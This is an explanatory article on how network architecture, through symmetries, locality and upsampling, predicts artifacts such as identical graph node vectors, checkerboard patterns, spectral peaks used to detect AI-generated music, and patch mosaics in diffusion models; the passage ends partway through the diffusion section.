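# Predicting representational artifacts in neural networks from architectural symmetries

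## What it means to predict an artifact from an architecture

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an optimizer, usually some version of gradient descent, changes the weights in small steps to bring the network's outputs on a set of examples closer to the desired ones. The architecture is what the designers fix before training, such as the number of units, the connections between them, and which connections share a weight. Some properties of the trained network follow from the architecture alone. In a convolutional network, for instance, the same small set of weights processes every patch of an image, so shifting the image shifts the output (borders aside), whatever the values of the weights. Researchers use such properties to predict particular errors, illusions and odd internal patterns in trained networks.

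A typical layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to each sum. Common choices are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. A layer's outputs for a given input are called its activations. Together they form a representation of the input, a list of numbers that all later computation uses in place of the original image, sentence or molecule. The representation is called learned because training determines what each number stands for.

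### Symmetry, bias and artifact

A symmetry group is a set of transformations, closed under combination and reversal, that leave some property of an object unchanged. An equilateral triangle has six: rotations by 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and three reflections. Doing any two in a row gives the same result as one of the six, and each can be undone by one of the six.

A function f is equivariant to a group if transforming the input transforms the output correspondingly, so that f(gx) = g f(x) for every transformation g in the group and every input x. It is invariant if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged, so that f(gx) = f(x). A network that traces the outline of a cat in a photograph should be equivariant to shifts, because the outline should move with the cat. A network that only reports whether the photograph contains a cat should be invariant to them. *A Tale of Two Symmetries*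 (Xie and Smidt, 2025) explains that engineers usually build an equivariant network by composing equivariant layers, because a composition of equivariant functions is also equivariant. This makes prediction practical, since one can check for equivariance layer by layer without looking at the weights.

A representational artifact is structure in a network's activations or outputs that comes from how the network is built or trained, not from the data or the task. Equivariance is an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a network favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. An inductive bias is not in itself a defect. Equivariance lets a network learn from fewer examples, and it produces an artifact only when the task requires an output that the symmetry forbids.

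A prediction based on symmetry goes wrong if it confuses equivariance, invariance and parameter symmetry. Equivariance and invariance describe how a network's outputs respond to changes in its inputs. A parameter symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the function computed by the network unchanged. For example, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. This implies that the numbering of neurons within a layer carries no meaning, but it has no bearing on how the network responds to a shifted image.

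A single component can have a symmetry too. The function tanh satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), and ReLU satisfies ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any positive c. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, show how such a property produces a symmetry of the weights. Take a two-layer network W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and σ is the activation function. If σ(gz) = gσ(z) for some invertible matrix g, then replacing W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂g⁻¹ doesn't change the output, since W₂g⁻¹σ(gW₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x). Without an activation function, g can be any invertible matrix. With ReLU it can only reorder the neurons and rescale them by positive factors, and with tanh it can only reorder them and flip their signs. The same g acts on the hidden activations, so the activation function also determines which transformations of the representation have no effect on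 the output. Predictions about individual neurons start from these symmetries, including the observation by Xie and Smidt that two neurons with identical weights stay merged under gradient descent.

Other built-in biases are not symmetries but still allow predictions. Locality means that each output depends only on a small neighbourhood of the input, so the parts of an input that cannot affect a given output are known in advance. Normalization forces a set of numbers to have a fixed total or scale. For example, the softmax function in language models turns a list of scores into positive shares that sum to one, so it must divide the full total among the candidates even when none is relevant. Causal order, used in many language models, means that each token (a word or piece of a word) can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can influence every later one but cannot be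 influenced by them.

### The fixed-point argument

The simplest forecast from symmetry takes two lines. Suppose that f is equivariant and that the transformation g leaves the input x unchanged.

Since gx = x, we have f(x) = f(gx).
Since f is equivariant, f(gx) = g f(x), and so f(x) = g f(x).

The output is therefore also unchanged by g. In general, the output of an equivariant network has every symmetry of its input and may have more. The argument doesn't depend on the weights, so it holds throughout training and for any dataset. Physicists call the general idea Curie's principle, after an 1894 paper by Pierre Curie.

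Smidt, Geiger and Miller (2020), in *Finding symmetry-breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks*, proved the principle for equivariant networks and tested it on four points in a plane. They trained one rotation-equivariant network to move the corners of a rectangle into a square, which it learned quickly and accurately. They trained another to move the corners of a square into a rectangle, and it failed however long it was trained. A quarter turn leaves the square unchanged but not the target rectangle. At each corner, the failed network's output had two equal peaks, one for a rectangle lying along the x axis and one for a rectangle lying along the y axis.

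A one-dimensional example shows how exact such a prediction can be. Xie and Smidt (2024), in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, consider the energy curve U(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + 1, which has minima at x = 1 and x = −1 and stays the same when x is replaced with −x. A reflection-equivariant network that takes in this curve and is meant to return the location of one minimum must therefore return a number equal to its own negative. The only such number is 0, which is the local maximum between the two minima.

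In *Symmetry Breaking and Equivariant Neural Networks*, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2023) prove that when a finite group acts linearly on lists of real numbers, the exactly symmetric inputs have measure zero, so a list drawn at random from a continuous distribution has practically no chance of being one. They give three reasons why symmetry is still a problem: the proof doesn't cover graphs and other discrete objects, physical data tend towards symmetric configurations, and ReLU sets many activations to zero, which can create ties in the middle of a network even when the input had none.

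Nearly symmetric inputs also constrain the output. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh show that ‖g f(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖gx − x‖, where k is the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. If g barely changes the input, it can change the output only slightly, unless k is large. This prediction is weaker than the one for exactly symmetric inputs, because k depends on the weights and training can raise it.

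### Graph networks and identical nodes

Graph networks are the clearest example of the argument. A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them, such as atoms and their bonds. In the standard design, which *Quantum Graph Neural Networks* (2026) calls message passing, every node starts with a vector. In each round, a node combines its neighbours' vectors with an operation that ignores their order (a sum, a mean or a maximum) and uses the result to update its own vector. All nodes use the same update function. Renumbering the nodes therefore only renumbers the output vectors, so the network is equivariant to permutations of the nodes.

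The path graph 1–2–3 has an edge between nodes 1 and 2 and another between nodes 2 and 3. Suppose each node starts with the number 1. Swapping nodes 1 and 3 gives back the same graph with the same starting values, so the two end nodes must receive identical vectors by the fixed-point argument. For example, if each node adds its neighbours' numbers to its own, the end nodes go from 1 to 2, then 5, while the middle node goes from 1 to 3, then 7. Another update function would give different numbers, but the end nodes would still agree in every round.

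This is harmless if the task is to predict a property of the whole graph. It is harmful if the network has to predict edges from node vectors, because nodes that a symmetry of the graph swaps must then get the same predicted neighbours, as Kaba and Ravanbakhsh note. If we add an unattached node 4 to the path and want a single new edge from it to one of the ends, the network has to score both candidate edges equally, so it predicts both or neither. *Improving Equivariant Networks with Probabilistic Symmetry Breaking* (Lawrence, Portilheiro and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from chemistry. A rotation-equivariant network that takes in benzene, a ring with sixfold rotational symmetry, cannot output dichlorobenzene, which lacks that symmetry because chlorine atoms sit at only two of the six positions.

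Symmetry alone does not explain every failure of graph networks. For example, no renumbering turns a ring of six nodes into two separate triangles. But every node in either graph has exactly two neighbours, so if all twelve nodes start with the same vector, they still have identical vectors after every round. A final step that sums or averages over the nodes must then give the same answer for both graphs. The answers match because messages do not identify the nodes they came from. A node's own information comes back to it after three steps around a triangle and after six around the ring, but nothing marks it as the node's own.

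The general form of this limit uses colour refinement, a graph theory procedure also known as the one-dimensional Weisfeiler–Leman test. *Random Search Neural Networks for Efficient and Expressive Graph Learning* (2025) describes a version in which every node starts with the same colour, and each step gives it a new colour determined by its current colour and the collection of its neighbours' colours. A message-passing network can give two nodes different vectors only if colour refinement gives them different colours. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) adds that a network can reach this limit if it never maps different collections of neighbours to the same result. The limit is therefore exact, and running colour refinement on a pair of graphs shows, before training, whether any network of this type could separate them.

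The known ways around this limitation confirm the diagnosis. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) lists additions to the input, such as node identifiers and positional encodings, and operators that use more of the graph's structure, such as the number of triangles that contain each edge. That number is zero for every edge of the ring and one for every edge of the triangles, so it distinguishes the two cases.

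### Mirror-image molecules

Many organic molecules come in two mirror-image forms that, like left and right hands, cannot be rotated into each other. The difference matters in medicine. *Field-based Molecule Generation* (Dumitrescu, Korpela et al., 2024) cites thalidomide, which has one toxic form, and estimates that about 27% of the molecules in GEOM, a popular dataset of drug-like molecules, contain a configuration of this kind.

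Designers of molecule networks want the output not to depend on how a molecule is oriented. A common way to achieve this is to give the network only the distances between pairs of atoms, which rotation does not change. Reflection does not change them either, so a molecule and its mirror image give the network identical inputs. The network must therefore produce the same output for both, even though the designers only set out to remove the effect of rotation.

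For networks that generate molecules, the argument applies to probabilities. Such a network typically starts from random noise and reshapes it step by step. *Boltzmann-Expected Molecular Design with Decoupled Annealing Flows* (2026) explains that if the noise is as likely as its mirror image and every step is equivariant to reflection, then each finished molecule is exactly as likely as its mirror image. The prediction is therefore that half the molecules will be left-handed and half right-handed, whatever the proportions in the training data. In a simplified experiment, Dumitrescu and colleagues found that the equivariant model did generate both forms equally often. Their own model, which represents atoms as blurred spots on a three-dimensional grid and has no built-in reflection symmetry, reproduced the proportions in the data.

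Removing the symmetry does not always solve the problem, however. Dumitrescu and colleagues report that dropping rotation invariance from networks that work on atom coordinates was not an easy fix. One possible reason, given in *Boltzmann-Expected Molecular Design*, is that a network free to treat the two forms differently may still learn the symmetry from its training data.

### Breaking the symmetry on purpose

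If a symmetric input causes the problem, adding an input that breaks the symmetry should fix it. For example, if the end nodes of the path get the random labels 0.3 and 0.9, swapping the nodes changes the input. This remedy is old and simple, but Kaba and Ravanbakhsh point out two drawbacks. The network respects the symmetry only on average over the random labels, and by their bound a smooth network needs a lot of noise to separate its outputs, which may hurt its performance on new data. They instead propose relaxing the symmetry requirement, so that the output has to follow a transformation of the input only up to a transformation that leaves the input unchanged. They derive layers that would meet this relaxed requirement but do not test them.

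What to add depends on why the answer is asymmetric. Lawrence, Xie and Smidt, in their section of the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023), distinguish tasks with missing information from tasks with several equally valid answers. Missing information can sometimes be recovered from the training signal. When Smidt and colleagues let gradient descent adjust an additional input along with the weights of their square-to-rectangle network, it produced an input that distinguishes the x and y directions, and the network then fitted the rectangle. When several answers are equally valid, the network needs a way to pick one at random.

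Lawrence and colleagues built such a method, SymPE. For a graph, it computes one number per node and sorts the nodes by that number, letting the sorting routine break any ties. It then gives each node a learned value based on its rank. They tested it on a network that compresses random graphs and then reconstructs their edges. At least 44% of the graphs had some symmetry.

| Addition to the input | Cross-entropy loss | Reconstruction error (%) |
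|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 3.9 |
| Random noise on each node | 10.1 | 2.3 |
| Random ordering of the nodes | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| Spectral features of the graph | 5.6 | 0.98 |
| SymPE | 3.7 | 0.77 |

The network had 101,074 parameters without any addition and 101,750 with SymPE, so extra capacity cannot explain the fivefold drop in error. Noise helped much less and left the loss unchanged. Results on generating small molecules were more mixed. SymPE cut the negative log-likelihood, a measure of how badly a model fits the data, from 129.7 to 30.3, but the share of chemically stable molecules rose only from 79.8% to 82.5%, which is within the baseline's reported spread of 5.6 points.

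### Four questions for any forecast

It is easy to find an artifact first and a symmetry to explain it afterwards. Four questions help to judge such a claim:

1. Did the forecast need trained weights?
2. Does it give the artifact's place, its shape or its size?
3. Does changing the architecture remove the artifact?
4. Could the data or the optimizer explain it instead?

The predictions for the path, the ring and the mirror-image molecules can be derived without knowing the network's weights. The bound for nearly symmetric inputs depends on the weights through the factor k, so it counts for less as a prediction. A derivation made after an artifact was discovered is an explanation, and it counts as a prediction only if it also implies something that nobody had yet measured.

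Predictions differ in how specific they are. For the path, the argument identifies which nodes will have identical vectors, but not what those vectors will be. For the square, it predicts a shape, with two equal peaks at right angles. For generated molecules, it predicts a proportion, an even split between left- and right-handed forms. The more specific the prediction, the fewer rival explanations can match it.

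Changing the architecture is the most direct experiment, provided that little else changes, as in the comparison of SymPE with a network of almost the same size. The result is harder to interpret if the artifact remains after the symmetry is removed. Lawrence and colleagues also trained networks to find the lowest-energy patterns of a grid of magnets. The equivariant network could not produce the striped and alternating patterns, as the fixed-point argument implies. But a network without built-in symmetry, trained on rotated and reflected copies of the data, did not recover the right patterns either. It may have learned the symmetry from those copies.

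Because of that possibility, the data need a separate test. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) proposes training a classifier to distinguish the original data from randomly transformed copies. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the data are about as symmetric as the architecture, and either could be the source of a symmetric output. If it succeeds easily, some orientations are more common in the data than others, and a network that shows no such preference probably lacks it because of its design. *Discovering Symmetry Breaking in Physical Systems with Relaxed Group Convolution* (2023) distinguishes this asymmetry in the dataset as a whole from asymmetry in a single example and asymmetry in the true relation between inputs and outputs. The fixed-point argument concerns single examples, so an asymmetric dataset does not weaken it. The optimizer also needs a separate check,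 because some widely used optimizers scale the update to each weight separately and can break a symmetry that the architecture preserves.

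## Upsampling layers: checkerboard patterns in images and spectral peaks in music

Networks that generate images or sound usually produce a compact description of the result first, then use upsampling layers to enlarge it in several steps until it has enough pixels or audio samples. A standard type of upsampling layer is the transposed convolution, which many researchers call deconvolution. It tends to leave a regular pattern in the output, whose spacing follows from the architecture. The pattern looks like a checkerboard in images and is a set of faint tones at fixed frequencies in music. The streaming service Deezer uses these tones to recognize AI-generated tracks.

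A transposed convolution enlarges its input by a factor k, called the stride. It inserts k − 1 zeros after each input value and then applies an ordinary convolution, so each output is a sum of neighbouring values weighted by a short list of numbers called the kernel. In symbols, y[n] = Σₘ x[m] w[n − km], where x is the input, w the kernel and y the output. With stride 2, for example, the input 3, 5 becomes 3, 0, 5, 0 before the convolution.

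The zeros break a symmetry. Moving the input by one step, the smallest possible shift, moves the output by k steps, so the only output shifts that correspond to input shifts are multiples of k. A constant input stays the same when it moves by one step, so by the fixed-point argument the output must repeat every k samples. The symmetry that would also make the output constant within those k samples is missing, so a pattern there is possible but not inevitable.

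The kernel determines whether the pattern appears. If the stride is k and every input value is 1, each output is the sum of every k-th kernel weight, starting from a weight that depends on the output's position. With stride 2 and three weights, the outputs alternate between w₀ + w₂ and w₁. The kernel (1, 1, 1) therefore gives outputs that alternate between 2 and 1, while (1, 2, 1) gives a constant 2. The output is constant only if all k sums are equal, which imposes k − 1 equations on the weights. Random weights practically never satisfy these equations, so training has to find weights that do.

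### Checkerboards in images

Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, attributed the checkerboard pattern to uneven overlap. Each input value contributes to as many outputs as the kernel has weights. If the kernel's length is not a multiple of the stride, some outputs receive more contributions than others. With stride 2 and length 3, some receive twice as many as their neighbours. In an image, the effect multiplies across the two axes, so some outputs receive four times as many contributions as others.

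Even overlap gives every output the same number of contributions, but the sizes of those contributions can still differ. For example, the kernel (1, 1, 1, 2) overlaps evenly at stride 2, but with a constant input of 1 its outputs alternate between 2 and 3. Odena and colleagues observed that networks with even overlap often learned similar but milder patterns. They add that avoiding the patterns completely would rule out many useful kernels, which may be why trained networks rarely avoid them.

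In their main experiment, they changed the upsampling layers of generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. They replaced some transposed convolutions with nearest-neighbour resizing, which repeats each pixel, followed by an ordinary convolution. When the last two layers used transposed convolutions, the images had patterns that repeated every 2 and every 4 pixels, as expected from two layers of stride 2. When only the last layer used one, the 4-pixel pattern disappeared, and when no layer did, both patterns disappeared. The same differences appeared in untrained networks with random weights, so neither the data nor the optimizer is needed to produce the patterns.

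The checkerboard pattern is most prominent in strong colours. Each layer usually adds a learned constant, called a bias, which can easily supply an average colour. The further a colour is from that average, the more the transposed convolution, which produces the pattern, has to contribute.

Training can also add checkerboard patterns, because backpropagation through a strided convolution applies a transposed convolution to the gradients. Odena and colleagues found that when a generator was biased neither for nor against checkerboards, a discriminator with stride 2 in its first layer caused strong ones, while a discriminator with an ordinary first layer caused only very mild ones. Such gradients also cause artifacts in DeepDream, which adjusts an image to activate chosen parts of a network. Applying the network at a different position in each step reduced these artifacts.

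### Peaks in the spectrum

Digital sound is a list of numbers, called samples, and the sampling rate is the number of samples per second. A spectrum shows how strong each frequency is in a sound. A pattern that repeats every k samples can contain only multiples of one frequency, the sampling rate divided by k. The audio counterpart of a checkerboard is therefore a series of evenly spaced peaks in the spectrum. *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis* (Pons, Pascual and colleagues, 2020) calls these peaks tonal artifacts and compares the upsampling layers that cause them. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2025) derives where the peaks must lie.

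Let fₛ be the sampling rate of a layer's input. Waves of frequency f and f + fₛ have the same value at every input sample, so the samples don't determine which one is present. This does not matter at the input's rate, which can represent only frequencies up to fₛ/2. Inserting zeros raises the rate to kfₛ and this limit to kfₛ/2. The enlarged signal then contains a copy of the input's spectrum around every multiple of fₛ.

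The input's spectrum usually has a very strong peak at 0 Hz, the constant component. Biases and ReLU strengthen this peak by pushing the average activation away from zero. The layer copies it to fₛ, 2fₛ and so on, up to kfₛ/2. Including the one at 0 Hz, there are ⌊k/2⌋ + 1 peaks, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, so a layer of stride 8 produces five. The convolution that follows multiplies this spectrum by the kernel's spectrum. Because the kernel has few weights, its spectrum changes slowly with frequency, so it normally raises or lowers a peak together with its surroundings, and the peak still stands out.

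Each further layer copies the peaks it receives and adds peaks from its own constant component. If the strides multiply to P, peaks can appear at ⌊P/2⌋ + 1 frequencies. Afchar and colleagues apply this to EnCodec, a network from Meta that compresses audio into short codes and reconstructs the sound with a decoder. *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022) gives the encoder strides of 2, 4, 5 and 8, which the decoder uses in reverse order. These strides multiply to 320, so one second of audio at 24 kHz corresponds to 24,000/320 = 75 steps of code.

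| Stage of the decoder | Stride | Sampling rate (Hz) | Possible peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | – | 75 | 1 |
| First upsampling layer | 8 | 600 | 5 |
| Second | 5 | 3,000 | 21 |
| Third | 4 | 12,000 | 81 |
| Fourth | 2 | 24,000 | 161 |

The 161 peaks are 75 Hz apart and run from 0 to 12,000 Hz. In the 48 kHz version, which has the same strides, the spacing is 150 Hz. Afchar and colleagues averaged the spectra inside that version's decoder while it processed real music and found peaks at the predicted frequencies after each layer.

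They suggest that the peaks could reveal the stride of every layer. The peaks' frequencies alone reveal only the product of the strides, since any decoder with a total stride of 320 has the same 161 peak frequencies. The individual strides can show up only in the peaks' heights. In the 24 kHz decoder, for example, the second layer's constant component also contributes to the peaks at multiples of 600 Hz, and the third layer's contributes to those at multiples of 3,000 Hz.

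EnCodec also shows that upsampling kernels can overlap evenly and still produce artifacts. Its kernels are exactly twice as long as their strides, which makes the overlap even. In *MUSEBENCH*, a large benchmark for detecting AI-generated music, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) sent a single click, which has a flat spectrum, through the 48 kHz version. The output's spectrum had regular ripples.

The Fourier derivation does not cover activation functions or connections that skip layers, and Afchar and colleagues use experiments to show that the peaks survive them. The symmetry argument covers much of what the derivation leaves out. These components treat every sample alike, so if the decoder's input is constant, its output must still repeat every 320 samples, apart from effects at the ends. Real music varies, but the argument also applies to averages. If every step of the code is alike on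 average, the average output can still depend on a sample's position within its block of 320.

### Places and heights

Afchar and colleagues conclude that the artifacts depend solely on the architecture. They tested this by training DAC, another audio codec, four times with the same configuration. Two runs used the same music collection with different random seeds, and the other two used different collections. The peaks were at the same frequencies in all four networks, but their heights differed slightly.

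The experiment supports the claim that the architecture fixes where peaks can appear. How strong they are depends on the weights, as Afchar and colleagues' own exception shows. If all the weights in the kernel are equal and the kernel is exactly as long as the stride, every peak except the one at 0 Hz disappears. Such a kernel repeats each input value k times, which is nearest-neighbour resizing. A transposed convolution could therefore learn to behave like the layer that Odena and colleagues recommend as a replacement. Ordinary training left the peaks in place in the four DAC networks, but this does not show what would happen if the training objective penalized them.

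Afchar and colleagues also argue that their result carries over to upsampling by linear interpolation, which draws a straight line between neighbouring values. They treat interpolation as inserting zeros and then applying an extra kernel. But interpolating a constant gives the same constant, so this kernel's spectrum is zero where the copied peaks of a constant component would be, and linear interpolation removes those peaks.

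The remedies have drawbacks. *Upsampling layers for music source separation* (2021) reports that interpolation can weaken some frequency bands, especially high ones, while transposed convolutions can add a buzzing noise. *Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis* (2025) also attributes steady ringing to the copied constant component, and introduces layers designed to avoid it. Models with these layers outperformed existing systems on singing, music and general audio, and matched them on speech. If music generators adopt such decoders, detectors that depend on the peaks will probably have less evidence to use.

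### Detecting AI-generated music

Because the peaks never move, they are easy to separate from the music. Afchar and colleagues average a track's spectrum over time, which blurs the changing notes into a smooth curve. They then subtract the curve's local minima, which leaves mainly narrow peaks, and keep the band from 5 to 16 kHz. A logistic regression classifies the track by comparing a weighted sum of these values with a threshold.

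The first test compared real tracks with versions of the same tracks that had passed through DAC, EnCodec or Musika, another open model. The detector classified 99.87% of the real tracks correctly and at least 99.68% of the versions from each model. A difference in musical style cannot explain this result, because both versions contain the same music. The detector recognizes audio that has passed through a decoder, whether or not a human made the music, so it would flag a human performance compressed with EnCodec.

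The second test used songs from the commercial generators Suno and Udio. The table shows the percentage that the linear detector, which has about 10,000 parameters, classified correctly, alongside published results for SpecTTTra, a transformer with 20 million parameters.

| Tracks | Linear detector | SpecTTTra |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 99.97 | 99 |
| Suno v3.5 | 100.00 | 100 |
| Suno v3 (not in training) | 100.00 | 96 |
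| Suno v2 (not in training) | 99.90 | 78 |
| Udio 130 | 100.00 | 100 |
| Udio 32 (not in training) | 39.83 | 96 |

These figures are weaker evidence for the theory. Suno and Udio do not publish their architectures, so nobody outside the companies can check the peaks against the strides. Afchar and colleagues also had to take their real tracks from a different collection than the SpecTTTra study, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable. They suspect that Udio changed its architecture between the two versions, which would explain the failure on Udio 32. SpecTTTra's success on Udio 32 suggests that generated music also contains clues other than the peaks.

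Deezer, where some of the researchers work, uses this kind of detection. In TechRadar's *What we're really fighting is people scripting computers* (2026), Deezer's head of research, Manuel Moussallam, says that "mathematical discoveries" about the generators let the company replace complicated AI detectors with plain signal processing. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), the service receives about 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day, which was more than half of new uploads at the June peak. Deezer says its tool misses about 2 in 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At that volume, it would miss about 180 AI-generated tracks a day and wrongly flag fewer than nine human ones.

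Independent tests of the published method found more errors. Liu and colleagues trained it on music from ten generators and tested it on ten-second excerpts. It missed 2.8% of the AI-generated tracks and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the human ones. With 30-second excerpts, the rates fell to 1.2% and 0.7%. On a separate collection of human music from before 2010, it wrongly flagged 5.6%, still the best result among nine detectors. Deezer's own system may differ from the published method, so these results do not refute the company's figures. Ordinary production work is one source of false alarms. *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) points out that editing can alter the spectrum of a human recording in ways that detectors may mistake for signs of AI.

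### Unfamiliar generators and edited tracks

The derivation also predicts that a detector with fixed frequencies should miss tracks from a decoder with different strides, because that decoder puts its peaks elsewhere. Liu and colleagues tested this by leaving one generator at a time out of training. The detector then missed 97.3% of tracks from Google's Lyria RealTime, 96.6% from Riffusion, 92.7% from Stable Audio Open and 61.3% from Udio, but only 3.4% from MusicGen and 0.5% from MAGNeT. The decoder is a better explanation for this detector's low miss rates on MusicGen and MAGNeT than the one Liu and colleagues suggest, which is that the two generators' training data overlap with each other's and with those of a third generator. Both generators use EnCodec, and the DAC experiment found the same peaks after training on different data.

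As Afchar and colleagues anticipated, edits that shift frequencies should also defeat the detector. When Liu and colleagues changed the pitch and speed of AI-generated tracks, the detector missed 93.6% of them. It missed far fewer after edits that leave frequencies in place: 5.2% after a change of loudness, 6.4% after equalization and 12.3% after MP3 compression.

Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, used a symmetry to fix the weakness. Playing a track 10% faster raises every frequency by 10%, which moves all the peaks by the same distance on a logarithmic frequency axis. Their detector slides a learned template of the peaks along this axis and keeps the best match, so such shifts don't change its answer, at least while the peaks stay within the band it examines. The table compares it with their implementation of Afchar and colleagues'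 detector on songs from Suno v5. The F1 score combines the share of AI-generated tracks that are flagged with the share of flagged tracks that are AI-generated, and a perfect score is 1.

| Training tracks | Test tracks | F1, fixed frequencies | F1, sliding template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Original | Speed changed | 0.008 | 0.732 |
| Speed changed | Original | 0.885 | 0.993 |
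| Speed changed | Speed changed | 0.675 | 0.986 |

The position of the best match also shows how much someone changed the speed, with an average error of 0.0004 on Suno v5. Shifting the pitch without changing the duration lowered the F1 score on Suno v5 to 0.279, but the detector still ranked most AI-generated tracks above human ones, so a different threshold might help. The detector also needs retraining for each new generator.

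Many tracks now combine human and AI-generated parts. *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues, 2026) used 240 songs that had a separate recording, or stem, for each instrument. The researchers passed some stems through EnCodec and mixed them with the originals in every combination. A convolutional detector that was more than 99% accurate on unmixed material gave a median score of about 0.05 when the processed stems supplied less than half of the sound energy. It recognized processed drums and guitar well, vocals only partly and bass hardly at all.

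The same decoder puts peaks at the same frequencies in every stem, so the difference must come from how far its traces stand out from the instrument's own sound. The processed and original spectra differed clearly above about 2,500 Hz for drums and guitar, but hardly at all for bass. But Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues smoothed these spectra, which hides narrow peaks, so the detector may instead have used broader changes that EnCodec makes to the sound. A network trained to estimate the processed share of the energy was off by 0.076 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The study used one codec at one setting and no music from actual generators.

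A simpler approach is to look for evenly spaced peaks without training on any generator. Bordovský, in *Generalising AI-Music Detection* (2026), tried this on seven generators and found that it did worse than guessing, because it also picked up the evenly spaced overtones of musical instruments. A second measure looked for frequencies that stay fixed while the music changes. It worked well for AudioLDM and MusicGen but failed on Suno and Udio, and Bordovský concludes that their polished output suppresses the artifact. However, the learned detectors of Afchar and Dugelay and their colleagues identify both generators almost perfectly on unedited tracks. If these detectors rely on the peaks, then the peaks are too weak for a general measure but strong enough for a detector that has learned which frequencies to check.

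## Convolutional diffusion models: extra limbs and patch mosaics

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. These models are known for drawing people with the wrong number of fingers or limbs. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, trace these errors to two properties of convolutional networks, locality and equivariance to shifts. Predicting the errors also requires the training images, unlike predicting checkerboard patterns, which appear even in untrained networks. Kamb and Ganguli work out the best function that a network with the two properties could learn from a given dataset, and assume that training comes close to it. This gives a formula that turns noise into images without a network.

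### Why an ideal diffusion model would only copy

Training adds noise to each image y to produce x = √a y + √(1 − a) ε, where ε is random noise and a falls from 1 (no noise) to 0 (only noise). The network learns to estimate ε from x. The best possible estimate equals, up to a known factor, the score function, which gives the direction in which the probability of x increases fastest. To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the score to adjust it slightly, while a rises back to 1.

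For a finite training set, the ideal score has an exact formula:

s(x) = Σ w(y) (√a y − x) / (1 − a)

The sum runs over all training images y. Each pulls x towards itself with a weight w(y), the probability that x is a noisy version of y rather than of another training image. This weight is proportional to exp(−‖x − √a y‖² / 2(1 − a)), so images closer to x pull harder.

At high noise levels, many images share the weight. As the noise falls, the closest one gets nearly all of it. If the squared distances from x to two training images (each scaled by √a) differ by 1, the ratio of their weights is about 1.6 to 1 when 1 − a is close to 1, and about 5 × 10²¹ to 1 when 1 − a is 0.01. Moving towards an image also raises its weight, which strengthens the pull towards it. The process therefore ends at an exact copy of a training image.

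Trained diffusion models sometimes reproduce training images, but much of what they generate is new, so they cannot be learning the ideal score exactly. Kamb and Ganguli asked how a convolutional architecture would prevent them from learning it.

### The best score under each constraint

If the network must be equivariant to shifts but can use the whole image, the best score has the same formula as before, except that the training set also includes every shifted copy of every image. Such a network could still only reproduce training images, possibly in new positions.

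Under locality alone, the score at each pixel depends only on a patch of the noisy image around it. Each pixel has its own weights over the training images, based on how closely its patch matches the patch at the same position in each image. Distant pixels can therefore move towards different training images. In a generated face, for example, the forehead could come from one photograph and the chin from another.

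With both constraints, the best score at pixel i is

sᵢ(x) = Σ wᵢ(p) (√a p₀ − xᵢ) / (1 − a), with wᵢ(p) proportional to exp(−‖Xᵢ − √a p‖² / 2(1 − a)).

Here Xᵢ is the noisy patch around pixel i, p runs over all patches of the same size from any location in the training images, and p₀ is the centre pixel of p. The weights for each pixel add up to 1.

Kamb and Ganguli interpret the formula as a guessing game in which each pixel uses only its own patch to guess which training patch it came from. The pixel then moves towards the average of the candidate patches' centre pixels, weighted by each patch's probability. Equivariance makes the guess harder because it must cover the patch's position as well as the image.

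They also prove that, if the process converges as the noise disappears, every pixel in the finished image equals the centre pixel of the training patch closest to its surroundings. They call such an image a patch mosaic. It is consistent within each small neighbourhood but not necessarily as a whole.

### Two training images, many outputs

The simplest example has a training set of one all-black and one all-white image, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. An ideal model would generate only these two images. Under the local formula, each patch comes from either the black or the white image, so a finished image must contain only black and white pixels. Each pixel must also match the majority colour in its patch.

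Under this rule, a single black pixel on white is impossible because its patch has eight white pixels. A vertical black band one pixel wide is also impossible, since each black pixel's patch has only three black pixels out of nine, but a band two pixels wide is allowed because it has six. A black square is impossible because the patch around each corner pixel has only four black pixels, but a 4 by 4 square without its corner pixels is allowed. A white image of 32 by 32 pixels has room for at least 25 of these cornerless squares, each of which can be present or absent, so two training images give at least 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible outputs.

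*How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (Ambrogioni, 2026) gives the formula for this case. If black is −1 and white is 1, the estimate of a pixel's clean value is tanh(√a S / (1 − a)), where S is the sum of the noisy values in its patch. This is a gradual version of the majority rule that becomes strict as the noise disappears. If the patch is the whole image, all pixels share the same S and must end up the same colour, so the model reproduces one of the two training images.

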